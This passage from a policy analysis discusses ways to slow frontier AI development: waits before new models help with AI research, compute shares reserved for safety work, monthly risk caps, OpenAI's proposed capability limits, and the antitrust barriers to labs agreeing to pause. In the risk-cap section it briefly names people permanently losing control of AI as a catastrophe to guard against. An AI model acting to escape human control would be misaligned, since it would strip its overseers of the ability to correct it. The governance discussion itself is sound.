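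The wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers can keep working with the older model. The earlier example of a lab that builds models A, B and C shows the effect. Suppose B and C would each take 120 days at the speed the researchers worked before they had A. With A's help they work 1.2 times as fast, and with B's help about 1.4 times as fast. If each new model has to wait before it can help, the lab finishes C on:

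- day 185 with no wait
- day 189 with a 14-day wait
- day 204 with a 60-day wait
- day 214 with a 90-day wait

Anthropic's voluntary rule would therefore delay this lab by about four days over two generations, and the longest version of Amodei's legal wait would delay it by about four weeks. Public releases of B and C would slip by about as much as their completion dates.

The delay grows as AI gets better at research. If A doubled the researchers' speed, B would take 60 days without a wait and 105 with a 90-day wait, a delay of 45 days instead of 15. If A didn't help, the rule would cause no delay. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks people who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research may be open to such a rule, since they expect it to have little effect.

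The group's own version is much stricter. It would let companies use a model in AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the example, neither A nor B would be old enough to help, so C would be ready on day 240. It could be later if the rule also barred models the researchers were using before A.

Amodei's wait applies only to a model that is "significantly" more capable, so a lab could make several small improvements and argue that none of them qualifies. A rule that counts nine months from the end of training would avoid most of that argument. Under either rule, inspectors would have to decide which work counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would prefer to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

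### Limits on development itself

The AI Futures Project offers the nine-month rule as one of four options. It thinks the US government could slow US companies today with hardly any preparation. The quickest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data before the pause, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

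A less drastic option would reserve, for example, 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. In Gan's model, three racing labs spend half their computing power on research, so this option would cut that share by 90%. Existing models would be easier to get because the labs would have more chips to run them on, but better models would arrive later.

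To discourage companies from disguising ordinary research as safety research, the group would make them publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so that rivals would get any useful discovery for free. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it only if the work proved useful. Companies would also have to stop training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, since they could otherwise use their customers' share to improve their own models.

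The fourth option is a limit on risk, which the AI Futures Project considers the best option if the government can do it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as people permanently losing control of AI. The government might set the limit at about 1% a month. The group admits that this is far higher than aviation safety rules allow, but thinks even 1% could be hard to achieve.

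A monthly limit on risk also has to be lower if development takes longer. Three companies that each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every month have a combined risk of about 40% over 17 months. At the same monthly rate, the combined risk over three years would be 66%. A slower pace therefore reduces the total risk only if it makes each month considerably safer.

Risk estimates would allow political favouritism, because officials could use them to punish a company they disliked. The group prefers computing limits in this respect because they apply equally to every frontier company. But the limits would also slow a company whose new model posed little danger.

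On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit to common capability limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said developers should show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. They argued that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

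It is impossible to estimate how much delay this would cause because OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki himself considers perplexity hard to compare between labs, and that it does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable, which is why OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

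OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about who should decide. OpenAI published a framework for federal regulation in June, but its November proposal relies on agreement between labs and gives governments no specific role. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wants the limits in law.

### Why the labs can't simply agree to wait

An agreement between labs might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

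Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, other developers pause similar models, and work resumes once the problem is fixed. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. There is little risk if each developer decides for itself, because there is no agreement, and the most if they sign a formal contract to pause. They could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor who triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still delay another developer's product.

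For a pause to work, labs need firm commitments, a way to check on each other and penalties for cheating. All of these are evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court.

Safety might not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. A court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. A federal promise not to sue would not remove that risk, since state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

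Each lab can still delay its own models without an exemption, as several did in 2026. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 also protects companies that share information about security flaws and incidents, and the Great American AI Act draft would have renewed it. Altman's view that labs needn't wait for an exemption is therefore reasonable for safety cases, which each lab can write alone. It is much less convincing for OpenAI's November proposal, because a commitment by competitors not to develop models beyond a common limit looks like the kind of agreement Felstead warns about.

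Amodei made a similar distinction in September. He urged companies to start setting standards together without waiting for a law, but accepted that some ways of coordinating the pace are "legally challenging, and will require government support", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption, but Felstead opposes a general one because labs could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

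Suppose three labs each spend $1 billion on a new model every 60 days, then agree, citing safety, to release one every 90 days instead. Each lab would make about four models a year instead of six and save about $2 billion. It might lose few sales, because no rival would have anything newer to offer. The labs would gain even if the extra 30 days made no model safer, and customers could not easily tell whether the delay had helped.

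An exemption could reduce this risk by covering only pauses that follow a failed safety test, with an outside body to confirm the failure and decide when work may resume. It could also exclude any discussion of prices or customers.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes developers stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The government would also set the length of the wait, rather than the companies that might profit from it. Those companies could still lobby over the text, as Anthropic did with its draft in October.
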